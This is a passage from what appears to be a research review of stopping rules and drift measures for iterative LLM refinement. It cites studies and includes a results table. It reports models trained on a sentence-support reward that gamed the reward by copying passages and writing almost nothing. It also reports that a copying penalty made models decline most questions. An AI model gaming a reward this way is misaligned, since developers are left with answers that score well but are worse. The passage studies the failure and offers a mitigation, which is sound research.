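A simple stopping rule ends refinement when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that, in repeated refinement, the change per round quickly falls to a small residual level. *AstroReview* (2025), a system for improving telescope proposals, stops after three rounds, or earlier if a new draft has a cosine similarity above 0.90 to the previous one and its score has changed by less than 1 point.

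Rules that stop refinement once drafts stop changing much save tokens but don't find the best answer. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, stopped when the embedding distance between successive drafts stayed below 0.06 for two rounds. On 60 questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with almost the same quality score. Stopping after the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and did at least as well. Choosing the best-scoring round for each question would have raised the quality score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that requires scoring every round against the known answer. Drafts can also stop changing while they still contain a false claim, so stability isn't evidence of faithfulness.

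Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, apply the earlier arithmetic of corrected and overturned answers to one answer at a time. If $b$ is the probability that the current answer is valid, $\alpha$ the recovery rate and $\beta$ the harm rate, the expected gain from one more round is

$$G = (1-b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta$$

Refinement should stop once $b$ reaches $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math, this threshold is the 65% break-even point found earlier. To measure drift, an answer could count as "valid" if it contains no unsupported claim.

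The evaluator has to estimate $b$ from imperfect checks. Suppose 70% of answers are valid at the start, and a judge accepts 90% of valid answers and 20% of invalid ones. If two of three independent checks accept an answer, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 86% that it is valid, and the system should stop. If only one accepts it, the probability is about 14%, and another revision is worthwhile. But repeated checks by one judge are rarely independent, so they provide weaker evidence than they would if they were.

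In a stress test on math problems, this rule used an average of 0.72 rounds of repair, and its share of valid results was 60.6 percentage points higher than that of always running five rounds. Wu and colleagues also show that the share of answers a judge accepts can keep rising while the share that are valid falls, for example if the judge's error rates change between rounds. A stopping rule based on acceptance alone would then stop too late.

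### Why a measure fails when refiners optimize it

Drift scores can be used to train refiners as well as to select rewrites, but *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. The researchers trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Supported sentences | Text copied from passages | Average words | Refusals | Exact-match score |
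|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| Support reward + KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| Support reward + copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

The support score became almost perfect while the answers got worse. The exact-match score, which measures whether the text contains the known correct answers, fell by more than a third. Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so the model learned to copy a little and write almost nothing else. A KL penalty stopped the extra copying but led to more refusals and less informative sentences. A penalty for copying made the model decline most questions.

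*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward that can cause the opposite problem, because it rose when answers contained more supported but irrelevant claims. Adding ten such claims to the 14-claim answer would raise its support from 11 of 14 (79%) to 21 of 24 (88%) without removing any unsupported claims.

Pham and colleagues got better results by giving credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that added information beyond the question, and that the passages supported. Across four models and five question sets, this lowered the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. They measured both changes with checkers that were not used in training. A developer who optimizes a drift score should also keep at least one automatic measure and a sample of human checks out of both training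 and selection.
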